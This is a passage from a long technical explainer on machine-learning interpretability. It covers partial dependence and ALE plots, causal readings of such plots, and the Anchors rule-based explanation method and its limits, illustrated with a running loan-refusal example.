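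Apley had anticipated the point with a simpler model, f = x₁x₂, where both features average zero and have a strong positive correlation. The partial dependence plot for x₁ is flat. The ALE plot is U-shaped, because raising x₁ raises the prediction for people with a positive x₂, who mostly have a positive x₁ already, and lowers it for the rest. Apley suggests that the U-shape may be more informative, since it reflects how predictions change near people's actual feature values. Grömping replies that the same argument would also justify marginal plots. *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* calls the bend unintuitive but not necessarily wrong, because there is no clear way to assign an interaction to one of two correlated features.

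The disagreement matters less in practice than it might seem. Grömping's case for partial dependence is strongest for models that extrapolate well, such as a correct linear formula. For one of her random forests, the partial dependence plot was nearly flat, while the ALE plot rose through the middle of the range at about the true rate. Because of her objection, she was still unwilling to trust ALE in general. Apley accepts that no single-feature curve should be interpreted alone when interactions are strong.

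Grömping's alternative is a stratified partial dependence plot. The analyst divides the data into groups by a second, correlated feature and draws a separate plot for each group, covering only the values that occur in it. Grömping tried this on a random forest that predicted the fuel economy of 392 car models, whose engine size and horsepower have a correlation of 0.90. The forest predicted much worse economy for larger engines among the least powerful cars, but engine size made little difference among the most powerful. The method reduces extrapolation and also shows the interaction between the two features, if the analyst chooses the right second feature.

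For everyday use, the textbook chapter recommends a partial dependence plot when features are uncorrelated. When they are correlated, it recommends drawing both a partial dependence plot and an ALE plot. If the two agree, the analyst should use the partial dependence plot because it is easier to understand, and if they differ, the analyst should rely on the ALE plot. If an auditor expects future applicants to be unlike those in the training data, the chapter recommends simulating those applicants and drawing an ALE plot from the simulated data.

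### When the plot shows a cause in the world

Even an accurate partial dependence plot can mislead, because it describes the model's predictions and people often read it as a description of the world. If a hospital's plot shows that predicted risk falls with treatment, readers may conclude that treatment lowers the risk. *Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) reports a result by Zhao and Hastie that, for this conclusion to be correct, the model's other features must satisfy the back-door criterion.

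A back-door path is a connection between a supposed cause and an outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the cause. Age creates one if it affects both who gets a treatment and who recovers. As *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning* defines it, a set of other variables meets the criterion if:

- none of them is a consequence of the supposed cause
- together they block every back-door path between the cause and the outcome

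When both conditions hold, the average outcome after setting the cause to v for everyone is

E[Y | do(V = v)] = average over z of E[Y | V = v, Z = z]

where "do" means that someone intervenes to set the value. A model that predicts the outcome well approximates E[Y | V = v, Z = z] with f(v, z), and averaging that over everyone's other features is exactly the calculation behind a partial dependence plot.

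Suppose a drug lowers every patient's risk by 10 percentage points, from 20% to 10% for the young and from 60% to 50% for the old. Doctors treat 20 of 100 young patients and 80 of 100 old ones. Average risk is 42% in the treated group and 28% in the untreated group, because most of the treated patients are old. If the model includes age, the plot compares the average prediction if all 200 patients were treated, (10 + 50) / 2 = 30%, with the average if none were, 40%, and so shows the drug's true effect. If the model omits age, it can at best predict 42% for treated patients and 28% for untreated ones, and the plot makes the drug look harmful.

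Queries can't show whether a common cause is missing, because that takes knowledge of how the data came about. An ALE plot requires the same knowledge. *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions* explains that predicting the effect of an intervention requires an adjustment set, a group of variables to hold fixed, that accounts for any common causes.

A feature can also be a proxy for the real cause. Zhu and Apley give the example of scurvy, which citrus fruit prevents because it contains vitamin C. A model that used only citrus consumption would predict less scurvy for sailors who drank boiled juice, but the juice didn't protect them because boiling degrades the vitamin. They accept that tools like partial dependence plots measure how a model uses its features, and see the tools' results as a starting point for causal studies.

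### Direct and total effects

The back-door criterion excludes consequences of the plotted feature because holding them fixed removes part of its effect. Loftus and colleagues illustrate this with parental income P, school funding F and graduates' starting salary S, in arbitrary units:

- F = 2P³ + noise
- S = F − P² + noise

Richer parents lead to better-funded schools, which raise salaries. With funding held fixed, however, higher parental income lowers them. The total effect combines both routes, giving 2P³ − P². Compared with a parental income of zero, the average changes in salary are:

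| Parental income | Direct effect (−P²) | Effect through funding (2P³) | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| 1.0 | −1.00 | +2.00 | +1.00 |
| 1.5 | −2.25 | +6.75 | +4.50 |

Suppose a model has learned the salary equation perfectly. Its partial dependence plot for parental income changes P for everyone but leaves F as it is, so it shows only the falling direct effect. A policymaker might conclude that raising parents' incomes would lower their children's salaries. In fact, raising parental income from zero to anything above 0.5 would increase them.

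Loftus and colleagues prove that this holds in general. A partial dependence plot always shows what they call the natural direct effect on the prediction, which is the effect of changing one feature while the others keep the values they already had. This is consistent with Zhao and Hastie's result, because if the plotted feature doesn't affect any of the others, none of its effect passes through them, and the direct and total effects are the same.

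The plot may not even show the true direct effect if the model has learned it wrongly. When Loftus and colleagues trained a random forest on the simulated data, the plot correctly showed that the forest's predicted salary rose with parental income at fixed funding, although the true direct effect is negative.

They propose a total dependence plot to show the total effect on the prediction. For each person, the explainer sets parental income to a new value, uses a causal model to estimate the resulting school funding, and queries the black box with both numbers. The plot averages these predictions over people. For the lender, suppose that each extra $1,000 of income leads people to borrow another $500. The partial dependence plot of the score would still rise by 1 point per $1,000 of income, while the total dependence plot would rise by only half a point. The same distinction affects advice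 based on counterfactuals.

The method requires a causal model of the features, which the black box can't provide. When the right causal model is uncertain, Loftus and colleagues suggest plotting the results under several candidates. In the salary example, they compare a model in which parental income affects school funding with one in which it doesn't, and show the range of curves between them. Algorithms can also propose candidate models from data, but may not resolve every causal question. On breast-tumour measurements, the algorithm Loftus and colleagues used linked cell size to cell shape but didn't determine which affects the other.

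## How does Anchors find a rule that is enough for a prediction?

Anchors explains one prediction at a time, unlike a partial dependence plot. It finds a rule that is almost always enough to produce that prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues published Anchors in 2018 and designed it to fix a weakness in LIME, their earlier method. LIME queries the model on altered versions of a case and fits a weighted sum of the features to the results, giving most influence to the versions closest to the original. The explanation is a list of weights, and a positive weight means the feature pushed the model towards its prediction.

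The list doesn't show which other cases it applies to. Ribeiro and colleagues use the example of a neural network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The network labels "This movie is not bad" positive, and LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight. The weight is accurate for this sentence, but a reader who applies it to a review containing "not good" will wrongly expect "not" to push that review towards a positive label too. The words "not" and "bad" together form an anchor for the first review. If a review contains both, the network almost always labels it positive. If either word is missing, the reader knows that the anchor doesn't apply.

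*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that give each feature a number, treats Anchors as a borderline case because its rules contain no such numbers. The survey includes Anchors partly because researchers still widely use it as a baseline.

### Precision and coverage

Let x be the case to explain, f the model, and z an altered input drawn from the perturbation distribution. A rule A is a set of conditions that are all true of x. Then:

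- precision of A = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z meets A)
- coverage of A = P(z meets A)

Precision is the sufficiency of the rule for the prediction, measured on altered inputs. A rule is an anchor if its precision reaches a chosen threshold τ, usually 0.95. One anchor always exists, because a rule that lists every feature of x has a precision of 1. It is also useless, since it applies to nothing except x. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore look for the anchor that applies most widely:

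maximise coverage(A), subject to P(precision(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

The constraint contains two probabilities. The threshold τ is the minimum share of altered inputs that must keep the original prediction. The explainer estimates the actual share from a limited number of queries, so its estimate may be too high by chance, and δ is the acceptable risk of wrongly concluding that a rule meets the threshold. With τ at 0.95 and δ at 0.05, users can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the altered inputs keep the prediction.

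### Ana's anchor

To test a rule on Ana's refusal, the explainer fixes the features in the rule at Ana's values and takes the others from each of the six applicants in turn. For example, the rule "income 40" changes C's row to an income of 40, a debt of 20 and six years in the job. This row scores 40 − 20 + 30 = 50, which is an approval, so it counts against the rule.

| Other values taken from | Income 40 | 2 years in job | Debt 10 | Income 40 and 2 years |
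|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | refused | refused | refused | refused |
| B | refused | refused | refused | refused |
| C | approved | refused | approved | refused |
| D | refused | refused | approved | refused |
| E | refused | approved | approved | refused |
| F | refused | approved | approved | refused |
| **Precision** | 5/6 | 4/6 | 2/6 | 6/6 |

No single condition reaches a precision of 0.95. Income comes closest, and adding Ana's years in the job raises the precision to 6/6, so the anchor is "income 40 and 2 years in the job". With those two values fixed, the lender refuses her no matter which applicant's debt replaces hers.

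Adding her debt to the rule instead, so that it fixes both her income and her debt, would lower the precision from 5/6 to 3/6. That is no better than an empty rule, since the lender refused three of the six applicants. Ana owes less than everyone except B, so her debt counts in her favour and fixing it makes refusals rarer.

The result is exact for these six rows, but different rows could change it. Someone with Ana's income and years but no debt would score 50 and be approved. None of the six applicants is free of debt, so the explainer never tests that combination.

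### Building the rule one condition at a time

Ana has three features, each of which is either in the rule or not, so there are only eight possible rules and the explainer can check them all. The number doubles with every extra feature, and a 20-word review already has more than a million. Most models also have far too many altered inputs to try every one. The algorithm therefore builds rules gradually and estimates their precision from samples:

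1. Start with the empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Make new candidates by adding one more condition to the current rule, once for each feature of the case that the rule doesn't yet use.
3. Query the model on altered inputs that meet each candidate's conditions, until it is clear which candidates have the highest precision.
4. Keep the best ten candidates, and check whether any of them reaches the threshold with enough confidence. If the evidence on a candidate is unclear, sample more.
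5. If a candidate passes and has wider coverage than any anchor found so far, record it.
6. Return to step 2 with each of the ten, and stop when there are no candidates left that could beat the recorded anchor.

Keeping several candidates at each round is called beam search. A simpler, greedy version keeps only the best one, and Ribeiro and colleagues point out that it can't undo a poor early choice. For example, neither "not" nor "bad" makes a review sound positive without the other, so a greedy search might start with a harmless word such as "movie" and end up with a longer rule than necessary. The greedy version also stops at the first anchor it finds, without comparing its coverage with that of other anchors.

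Adding a condition to a rule never increases its coverage. Once the algorithm has recorded an anchor, it can therefore discard any candidate that doesn't have wider coverage, along with every rule made by adding conditions to that candidate. Estimating coverage takes little computation, because the explainer only checks whether inputs meet the conditions and doesn't query the model. The documentation of Alibi, an open-source library that includes Anchors, gives a default of 10,000 samples for this estimate.

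### Deciding which rules to sample

Step 3 uses most of the queries. Some candidates are clearly bad after a few samples, while others need hundreds to tell apart, so sampling them all equally would waste queries. Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing several slot machines, or arms, with unknown payout rates. Each candidate rule is an arm. To pull it, the explainer generates one altered input that meets the rule and queries the model. The reward is 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes, so the average reward is the rule's precision. The goal is to identify the most precise rule in as few pulls as possible, not to maximize the total reward along the way.

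Jamieson and Nowak, in *Best-arm Identification Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits in the Fixed Confidence Setting*, describe the strategy that Anchors uses, known as LUCB. After sampling every arm once, it repeats two steps:

- Find the leader, which is the arm with the highest average so far, and the strongest rival, which is the other arm whose true average could plausibly be highest.
- Sample both, and stop when the lowest plausible value for the leader is above the highest plausible value for the rival.

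For Ana, income would soon be the leader and years in the job its rival, and LUCB would make few further queries about debt. An older strategy samples every surviving arm equally and drops an arm only when it is clearly not the best. When Jamieson and Nowak simulated six arms, LUCB concentrated on the best arm early, while the older strategy gave little indication of which arm was best until late in the run.

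Anchors uses a slightly different version because it keeps ten candidates and accepts near-ties. It stops once there is high confidence that the least precise of its ten is at most a tolerance ε less precise than the true tenth-best candidate.

How soon the sampling can stop depends on the width of the confidence intervals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, described a forerunner of Anchors that used Hoeffding bounds, whose width depends only on the number of samples. The 2018 version uses intervals from Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*, which is why the full name of its strategy is KL-LUCB. They rest on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities p and q are:

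KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If a share p of n altered inputs kept the prediction, the lowest plausible precision is the smallest q for which n × KL(p, q) is no more than ln(1/δ). Such intervals are much narrower near 0 and 1, and an anchor's precision is always near 1. Suppose 98% of the altered inputs keep the prediction and δ is 0.05. A single check that the precision is above 0.95 then needs about 250 queries with the KL interval and about 1,660 with Hoeffding's. The real algorithm checks repeatedly, so it has to use somewhat wider intervals.

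Ribeiro and colleagues set the threshold at 0.95, the beam at ten rules, the tolerance ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05. They call these values reasonable but did not test how much the anchors change with other values. The tolerance is fairly loose, since a rule with a precision of 0.75 could replace one with a precision of 0.85 during the search. This can reduce coverage, but the final anchor must still pass the check against the threshold.

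### Altered inputs for tables, text and images

The algorithm is the same for any kind of data, but the explainer has to supply a way of altering it.

For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues fix the features in the rule and take all the other features together from one row of a real dataset, as in Ana's case. A rule with an exact income would apply to hardly anyone, so the software first divides numerical features into ranges, such as tenths of the population. Suppose it splits the six applicants into thirds, which puts Ana in the lowest third for both income (30 or 40) and years in the job (1 or 2). These values can be combined in four ways, and none leads to approval with any of the six debts. "Income at most 40 and at most 2 years in the job" is therefore an anchor too. It also covers B, which doubles the coverage from 1/6 to 2/6.

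On data from the Lending Club website, one anchor for a prediction that a loan would go bad was a FICO credit score of at most 649. For a middling score, the anchor for predicting a good loan also needed a condition on loan size. On data about released prisoners, an anchor for predicted re-arrest included being male and black. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the model would be unfair if a court used it to decide on bail.

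For text, the words in the rule stay and the others may change. In the 2018 paper, each changed word is replaced by a random word of the same part of speech, with similar words more likely, so the sentences stay coherent. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) explains that the released software uses a cruder method by default. In effect, each word outside the rule has a 50% chance of being replaced by a placeholder that means "unknown". If the rule fixes "not" and "bad" in "This movie is not bad", the other three words give eight equally likely versions, one of which is "not bad" preceded by three placeholders. Many such versions are meaningless, and a model may respond to them oddly. Alibi also offers a third option, in which a language model chooses the replacement words.

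Lopardo and colleagues also found that the released code looks for the shortest anchor instead of the one with the widest coverage, because computing coverage can take a lot of computation and the user may not have a collection of texts to compute it on. Short rules tend to apply more widely. In one of their examples, the anchor for a positive restaurant review is the four words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine". Its precision is 0.97 and its coverage is 0.12, which means that 12% of the reviews in the collection contain all four words.

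They also worked out which words the search should select for a linear classifier, a simple model that adds up a weight for each word. Their analysis assumes an idealised search that tries every possible rule. Under some technical conditions, the anchor contains only words that push towards the prediction. The search adds them in order of weight multiplied by a measure of rarity, until the precision is high enough. Similarly, Ana's debt stays out of her anchor because it pushes towards approval. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, report that the actual software broadly followed this order on models trained on three sets of reviews, and more closely for reviews that were harder for the model to classify.

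For images, the software divides the picture into patches of neighbouring, similar pixels. It keeps the patches in the rule and replaces the rest with another picture. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a photograph that a network had labelled "beagle" and found that a few patches of the dog were enough for that label. The network still predicted "beagle" with over 90% confidence when those patches appeared underwater, in the sky or on a human body. They admit that these images are bizarre, but the images show that the network can label a picture "beagle" even when the dog's legs are missing.

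Some anchors expose a fault in the model. One system, given a photograph of a dog, answered "dog" to the question "What animal is featured in this picture?" The anchor for that answer was the single word "What", and the system also answered "dog" when the question was about the floor.

### How well anchors predict new cases

High precision on altered inputs doesn't guarantee high precision on real ones. Ribeiro and colleagues used simulated users to check whether it holds on three datasets, on adults' incomes, the re-arrest of released prisoners and Lending Club loans. They trained three models on each dataset: a logistic regression (a linear model), a set of 400 decision trees and a small neural network. They then generated an anchor for every case in one part of the data and applied these anchors to a separate test set. The simulated user predicted the model's output only where an anchor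 applied.

LIME doesn't specify where its explanations apply, so the researchers compared anchors with two kinds of LIME user. A naive user applies every explanation to every test case. A tuned user predicts only when the explanation gives a probability above a cut-off, which the researchers chose to match the precision of anchors on the test set. All figures are percentages.

| Data | Model | Precision, anchors | Precision, naive LIME | Coverage, anchors | Coverage, tuned LIME |
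|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | logistic | 95.6 | 81.0 | 10.7 | 21.6 |
| Income | trees | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| Income | network | 95.6 | 79.6 | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| Re-arrest | logistic | 95.8 | 76.6 | 6.8 | 17.3 |
| Re-arrest | trees | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Re-arrest | network | 93.4 | 65.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Loans | logistic | 99.7 | 80.2 | 28.6 | 12.2 |
| Loans | trees | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |
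| Loans | network | 96.7 | 77.0 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

The anchors' precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, so they met the 0.95 threshold on real cases with only two small shortfalls. Naive LIME's precision never exceeded 81%. Coverage results were mixed, with tuned LIME ahead in five of the nine rows. But no real user could do the tuning, because it requires knowing the model's answers on the test set, and the right cut-off varied from 67% to 91%. The experiment therefore supports the claim that anchors make clear where they apply, but it doesn't show that they apply more widely than a linear explanation could. Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a study with 26 people.

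The coverage column matters more for understanding the model as a whole. For the neural network trained on re-arrests, anchors applied on average to about one person in 90.

### Describing a whole model with a few anchors

Anchors selected at random for an auditor to read would repeat one another, so Ribeiro and colleagues choose a small set that together covers as many cases as possible. Their procedure first takes the anchor with the widest coverage, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most cases the set doesn't yet cover. If the first anchor covers 30% of cases, a second that covers a different 10% adds more coverage than one that covers 25% but overlaps almost entirely with the first.

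The procedure never reconsiders a choice, so it may miss the best set. But the number of new cases an anchor would add never increases as the set grows. This property, called submodularity, guarantees that the chosen set covers at least 63% as many cases as the best set of the same size.

For the trees trained on re-arrests, an average anchor covered 4.8% of cases, and ten well-chosen anchors together covered about half. With the 2016 forerunner of Anchors, just two rules covered 65% of cases for a model of adults' incomes and 81% for a model of hospital readmissions. Each of these models was also made of 400 trees. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the two models behave simply over much of their data, which suits the method. The rules don't explain the remaining 35% or 19% of cases, which may be the ones an auditor most needs to understand.

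### The cost in queries, and a way to reuse earlier work

Every explanation in the 2018 paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes. Most of that time goes on querying the model, so larger models take longer to explain. *ReasonX* (2026) presents a rival method that trains a decision tree to imitate the black box and reads its rules from the tree. It ran roughly 10 to 100 times faster than Anchors, but it sometimes returned no rule because the tree's confidence in a case was too low. Anchors always returned a rule, and its rules were shorter on average. In the same tests, raising the precision threshold made the anchors longer and reduced their coverage.

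Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MAnchors*, keep the original kind of rule and speed up the search by remembering earlier results. When their system explains a case, it also stores a half-finished rule from the search, one that has reached a precision of 0.8. For each new case, it looks up the most similar case in its memory. If the two are similar enough, it proceeds in two steps:

1. It translates the stored rule into the features of the new case. For example, a stored rule might contain the word "best" from "This is the best movie that I've ever seen". If the new text is "He was really nice today and helped me a lot", the closest word is "nice", so the rule becomes "nice".
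2. It continues the usual search from that rule, adding conditions until the precision reaches 0.95.

If nothing in the memory is similar enough, the system runs the ordinary search and stores the result for later.

The gain was largest for the slowest model, Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Anchors took an average of 513 seconds to explain how the model judged the sentiment of a film review. MAnchors took 59 seconds, which is 8.74 times faster, and used 87% fewer samples. For the other five models, which classified incomes, reviews or images, MAnchors was between 1.69 and 2.11 times faster. Some of these gains hardly matter, since Anchors already took only 0.23 seconds to explain a small neural network.

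The final check on precision is the same as before, so precision hardly changed. But a translated rule may contain conditions that don't quite fit the new case, and the search then has to add more. For Llama 3, the average anchor grew from 4.3 words to 5.4, and its coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. For Gemma 2, another language model, coverage on one set of reviews fell from 0.17 to 0.13. Yu and colleagues set δ at 0.6 for both methods, compared with 0.05 in the 2018 paper, so their timings are for anchors with a looser guarantee.

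A lender that explains thousands of refusals a day would benefit from such a memory, because many applicants resemble earlier ones. Ana is asking about a single decision, so her explainer would start with an empty memory and have to run the full search.

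## What does an anchor leave out?

Ana's anchor, "income 40 and 2 years in the job", has perfect precision but leaves out debt, even though the lender would approve her if she paid off her debt of 10. The explainer didn't detect this because all six applicants have debts.

An anchor's precision describes only the altered inputs that the explainer generates. Suppose a seventh applicant, G, has Ana's income and years in the job but no debt. Once G joins the pool, Ana's rule keeps the refusal in only 6 of 7 altered rows, or 86%, below the 0.95 threshold. Her anchor then has to list all three features, although neither Ana nor the model has changed. A bigger pool might not reveal that the rule omits debt. If 4% of several thousand applicants had no debt, the rule would have a precision of 96% and still count as an anchor. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that LIME's perturbation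 distribution is closely related to that of Anchors, so LIME has the same limitation.

Even a rule without exceptions is a poor guide to changing a decision. Ana can learn from her anchor that her income and years were enough for a refusal, but not which of them to change or by how much. She might also wrongly conclude that paying off her debt would be pointless.

### Long rules and conflicting rules

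G's score is 50, exactly at the cut-off. With the other values taken from the original six applicants, the best rules with two conditions keep G's approval in only five of six rows. G's anchor therefore needs all three features and fits hardly anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that predictions near the decision boundary, or of very rare outcomes, may need rules this specific. In their example, a model gave a man a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000 a year. His anchor used nine of his twelve features, including his country, race, age range and occupation. A reader learns little from it except that the man is close to the boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME's weights may be more useful in such cases, even though readers may still apply them to the wrong people.

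Ana's original anchor also applies to G and predicts a refusal, but G's own anchor predicts an approval. Ribeiro and colleagues consider such conflicts unlikely because anchors have high precision, and they recommend alerting the user and perhaps raising the precision threshold. But a higher threshold leaves the reader with more rules to learn. When *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) raised it for tree-based models on six datasets, the number of distinct anchors grew.

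### Rules built from ranges

Anchor rules replace exact numbers with ranges, which can also hide differences in the model's predictions. Seldon's *anchor tabular*, a page of the Alibi documentation, gives default cuts at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. These cuts don't depend on the model, so it may give different predictions for people in the same range.

When the explainer split the six applicants into thirds, Ana had an anchor. Suppose it splits them in half instead, so that her ranges are an income of 30 to 50, a debt of 5 to 20 and one to three years in the job. Combining the applicants' values freely gives these results:

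- income and years in range: refused in 48 of 54 combinations, or 89%
- income, years and debt in range: refused in 21 of 27 combinations, or 78%

No other rule does better, so Ana has no anchor. A rule that lists all her exact values always has a precision of 1, but a rule that lists all her ranges may not.

Lopardo and colleagues describe a modified version of Anchors, by Delaunay and colleagues, that learns from the data the fewest ranges needed to separate the outcomes. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2021) describes a method that doesn't use preset ranges. It finds the smallest set of features that keeps the prediction the same with high probability, then looks for the largest box of values around the case in which this remains true at every point. An anchor has to be precise only on average over its ranges, so it can contain a group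 of people who mostly get the opposite decision. Amoukou and Brunel's method estimates the probabilities from real cases and the model's predictions for them, without altered inputs.

Anchors also samples at random, so an applicant who asked twice about the same refusal could receive two different explanations. Amoukou and Brunel call the method unstable, and Lopardo and colleagues ran it ten times on positive reviews to account for the randomness.

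### Which words the text version picks

Lopardo and colleagues tested the text version of Anchors on models simple enough that the correct explanation is known. One model labels a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", Anchors correctly returns both words. But when a review contains "very" five times, Anchors usually leaves it out.

The cause is the software's 50% chance of replacing a word outside the rule, which applies separately to each occurrence. If the rule contains only "good", the prediction changes only when every "very" disappears:

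- four occurrences: probability (1/2)⁴ = 6.25%, so the precision of "good" alone is 93.75%
- five occurrences: probability (1/2)⁵ = 3.1%, so the precision of "good" alone is 96.9%

With five occurrences, "good" passes the 0.95 threshold by itself. The model still requires "very", but a reader can't tell that from the anchor.

Lopardo and colleagues also prove that their idealised search never includes a word that the model ignores, but the released software, which estimates precision from samples, sometimes does.

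When the model is very confident, the choice of words in an anchor is partly arbitrary, because many short rules pass the threshold and the software in effect picks one at random. For a linear model of Yelp reviews, the researchers compared each anchor with the words their analysis predicted, scoring 1 for identical sets and 0 for no words in common. The average was 0.35 over all positive reviews, but 0.80 for those on which the model was less than 75% confident. When the model is very confident about a review, a word in the anchor may therefore be no more important than several words outside it.

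The same analysis roughly applies to neural networks if the sensitivity of the network's output to each word replaces the word's weight. For a ten-layer network trained on film reviews, the average score was 0.55, and 0.81 for the low-confidence reviews. These sensitivities could be used to approximate an anchor without the search, but computing them requires access to the network, which an explainer limited to queries doesn't have.

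### More realistic images

Anchors pastes image patches onto an unrelated picture, so Ribeiro and colleagues accept that the resulting anchors can't be used to compare images. *GANchors* (David, Keane and Noh, 2019) argues that such explanations are not trustworthy at all, because the pasted images look like nothing in the model's training data.

One method fills the gaps with a generative adversarial network, which is trained to produce new images that resemble a given collection. The method searches for a generated image that closely matches the patches in the rule, then uses it for the rest of the picture. On handwritten digits, pasting took 0.08 minutes per explanation, while the generated version took 34.87 minutes at first and 1.62 after several improvements. The anchor now also depends on the generative network, whose images may not be realistic.

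### Rules that hold for every possible input

Logic offers a stricter kind of explanation that doesn't depend on sampling. For a model f and a case x, a set S of features is sufficient if

f(z) = f(x) for every possible input z that has the same values as x on S

The set is minimal if it stops being sufficient when any one of its features is removed. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, compute such sets for models made of decision trees. They translate the model into a logical formula and use a solver, a program that either finds an input satisfying a formula or proves that there is none. The procedure is:

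1. Fix all the features at the values they have in the case.
2. Free one feature, and ask the solver for an input that keeps the remaining fixed values but gets a different prediction.
3. If there is no such input, leave the feature free. If there is one, fix the feature again.
4. Repeat for each of the other features.

If debts can be zero, the solver finds an exception each time it lets one of Ana's features vary. Her exact explanation is therefore her entire application, which is correct but gives her no new information.

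The result can also be short. In the paper's example, a small model sorts animals into classes, and knowing that a bear produces milk is enough to guarantee the prediction "mammal". Anchors explained the prediction "reptile" for a pit viper with the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The exact rule has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, no fins, no legs, a backbone and a tail.

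A sufficient set computed from a sample of cases has a weaker guarantee. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) studies sample-based explainers, whose explanations are guaranteed to be consistent only within the dataset. Ana's two-condition anchor is sufficient in this sense for the six applicants.

### How often anchors fail an exact check

Ignatiev and colleagues used the solver to look for exceptions to anchors on five datasets, including COMPAS, which covers criminal defendants. Each model had 50 shallow trees per class. The table shows the share of anchors with at least one exception and compares their average length with that of exact, minimal rules.

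| Data | Anchors with an exception | Conditions, anchors | Conditions, exact rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending Club loans | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Re-arrest | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

LIME did no better overall, and between 24% and 94% of its explanations had exceptions. In this test, a single exception counts as a failure, even if no real person has that combination of features. Anchors was not designed to meet that standard, since it deliberately allows up to 5% of altered inputs to be exceptions. The results therefore show that an anchor is not a guarantee, without measuring how often it is wrong.

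In the same year, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, measured how common the exceptions are. They used binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal signals are all either −1 or 1, which makes the network easy to translate into logic. A counting program then estimated

precision = (number of possible inputs that meet the rule and keep the prediction) / (number of possible inputs that meet the rule)

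For 300 cases from each of three datasets, Anchors estimated an average precision of about 0.99. The counted precision differed from this by an average of 0.13 for loans, 0.25 for re-arrest and 0.34 for income, mostly because Anchors overestimated it. The true precision for income was therefore roughly 0.65. When the researchers counted only inputs close to the original case, meaning those that differed from it in at most half of the features outside the rule, the gaps shrank to 0.08 for loans, 0.21 for re-arrest and 0.20 for income.

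These figures seem to contradict the experiment with simulated users, in which anchors were right about 93% to 100% of the real test cases they covered. But the two studies used different models and different inputs. Counting gives equal weight to every possible combination of features, including many that never occur, while Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on data from real people. An auditor predicting decisions about future applicants can put more trust in the simulated-user results, provided those applicants resemble past ones. Ana has more reason to care about the counts, because the change she is considering may give her a combination of features that is rare in the data.

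### What a guarantee costs

The exact method needs the model's formula, so an explainer that can only query the model can't use it. Such an explainer may have to try every input that meets a rule to prove that the rule has no exceptions. If the rule leaves 20 yes/no features free, that means more than a million inputs.

Even with the formula, finding a minimal set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large model. Finding the smallest possible set is harder still. Ignatiev and colleagues needed less than half a second on average to repair a faulty anchor on four of the datasets. On the German credit data, which has 21 features, a repair took 8 seconds and finding the smallest set took 63 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for Anchors. They expect the method to suit small and medium-sized models.

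Exact rules can also be too long to be useful. In *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) point out that a single feature can be enough to determine the prediction in 99% of cases, even when the only rule without exceptions lists every feature. They therefore allow a small error rate, as Anchors does, and try to guarantee a short rule.

Anchors does not guarantee that every condition it returns is relevant. Suppose a model approves applicants exactly when two particular yes/no features out of 1,000 have the same value. Fixing both determines the decision, but fixing only one leaves the chance of approval at 50%, just as fixing an irrelevant feature does. A search that adds one condition at a time therefore has no basis for selecting either of them first, and may add hundreds of irrelevant conditions before it includes one of the two.

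The algorithm of Blanc and colleagues relies on a decision tree that imitates the model. The whole tree may be too big to build, so the algorithm works out only the path that a given case follows. At each step it adds the feature that does most to keep the prediction stable when the others change at random. It then queries the model to check the rule's precision. For all but a small, chosen share of cases, the rule is precise enough, and its length is limited by the number of features that exact rules for the model need on average, however many features there are in total. The proof assumes yes/no features and treats all combinations as equally likely, but in real loan applications some combinations are more common than others.

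*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) makes a different compromise, for random forests and binarized networks. Its method accepts a rule if removing any single condition would lower the precision below the threshold, but doesn't check whether several conditions could be removed together. The two checks can disagree because a longer rule isn't always more precise. For example, adding Ana's debt to "income 40" lowered the precision from 5/6 to 3/6. In the paper's preliminary tests, sampling and counting gave similar results for thresholds up to 0.97. This suggests that the large gaps in the earlier counting study came mainly from the choice of inputs, and much less from taking too few samples.

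Counting has become more practical. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) presents a counter that handles the network's constraints without first expanding them into a much longer formula. The counter also produces a certificate of the result, which a separate program can check.

### How sufficient sets and changes determine each other

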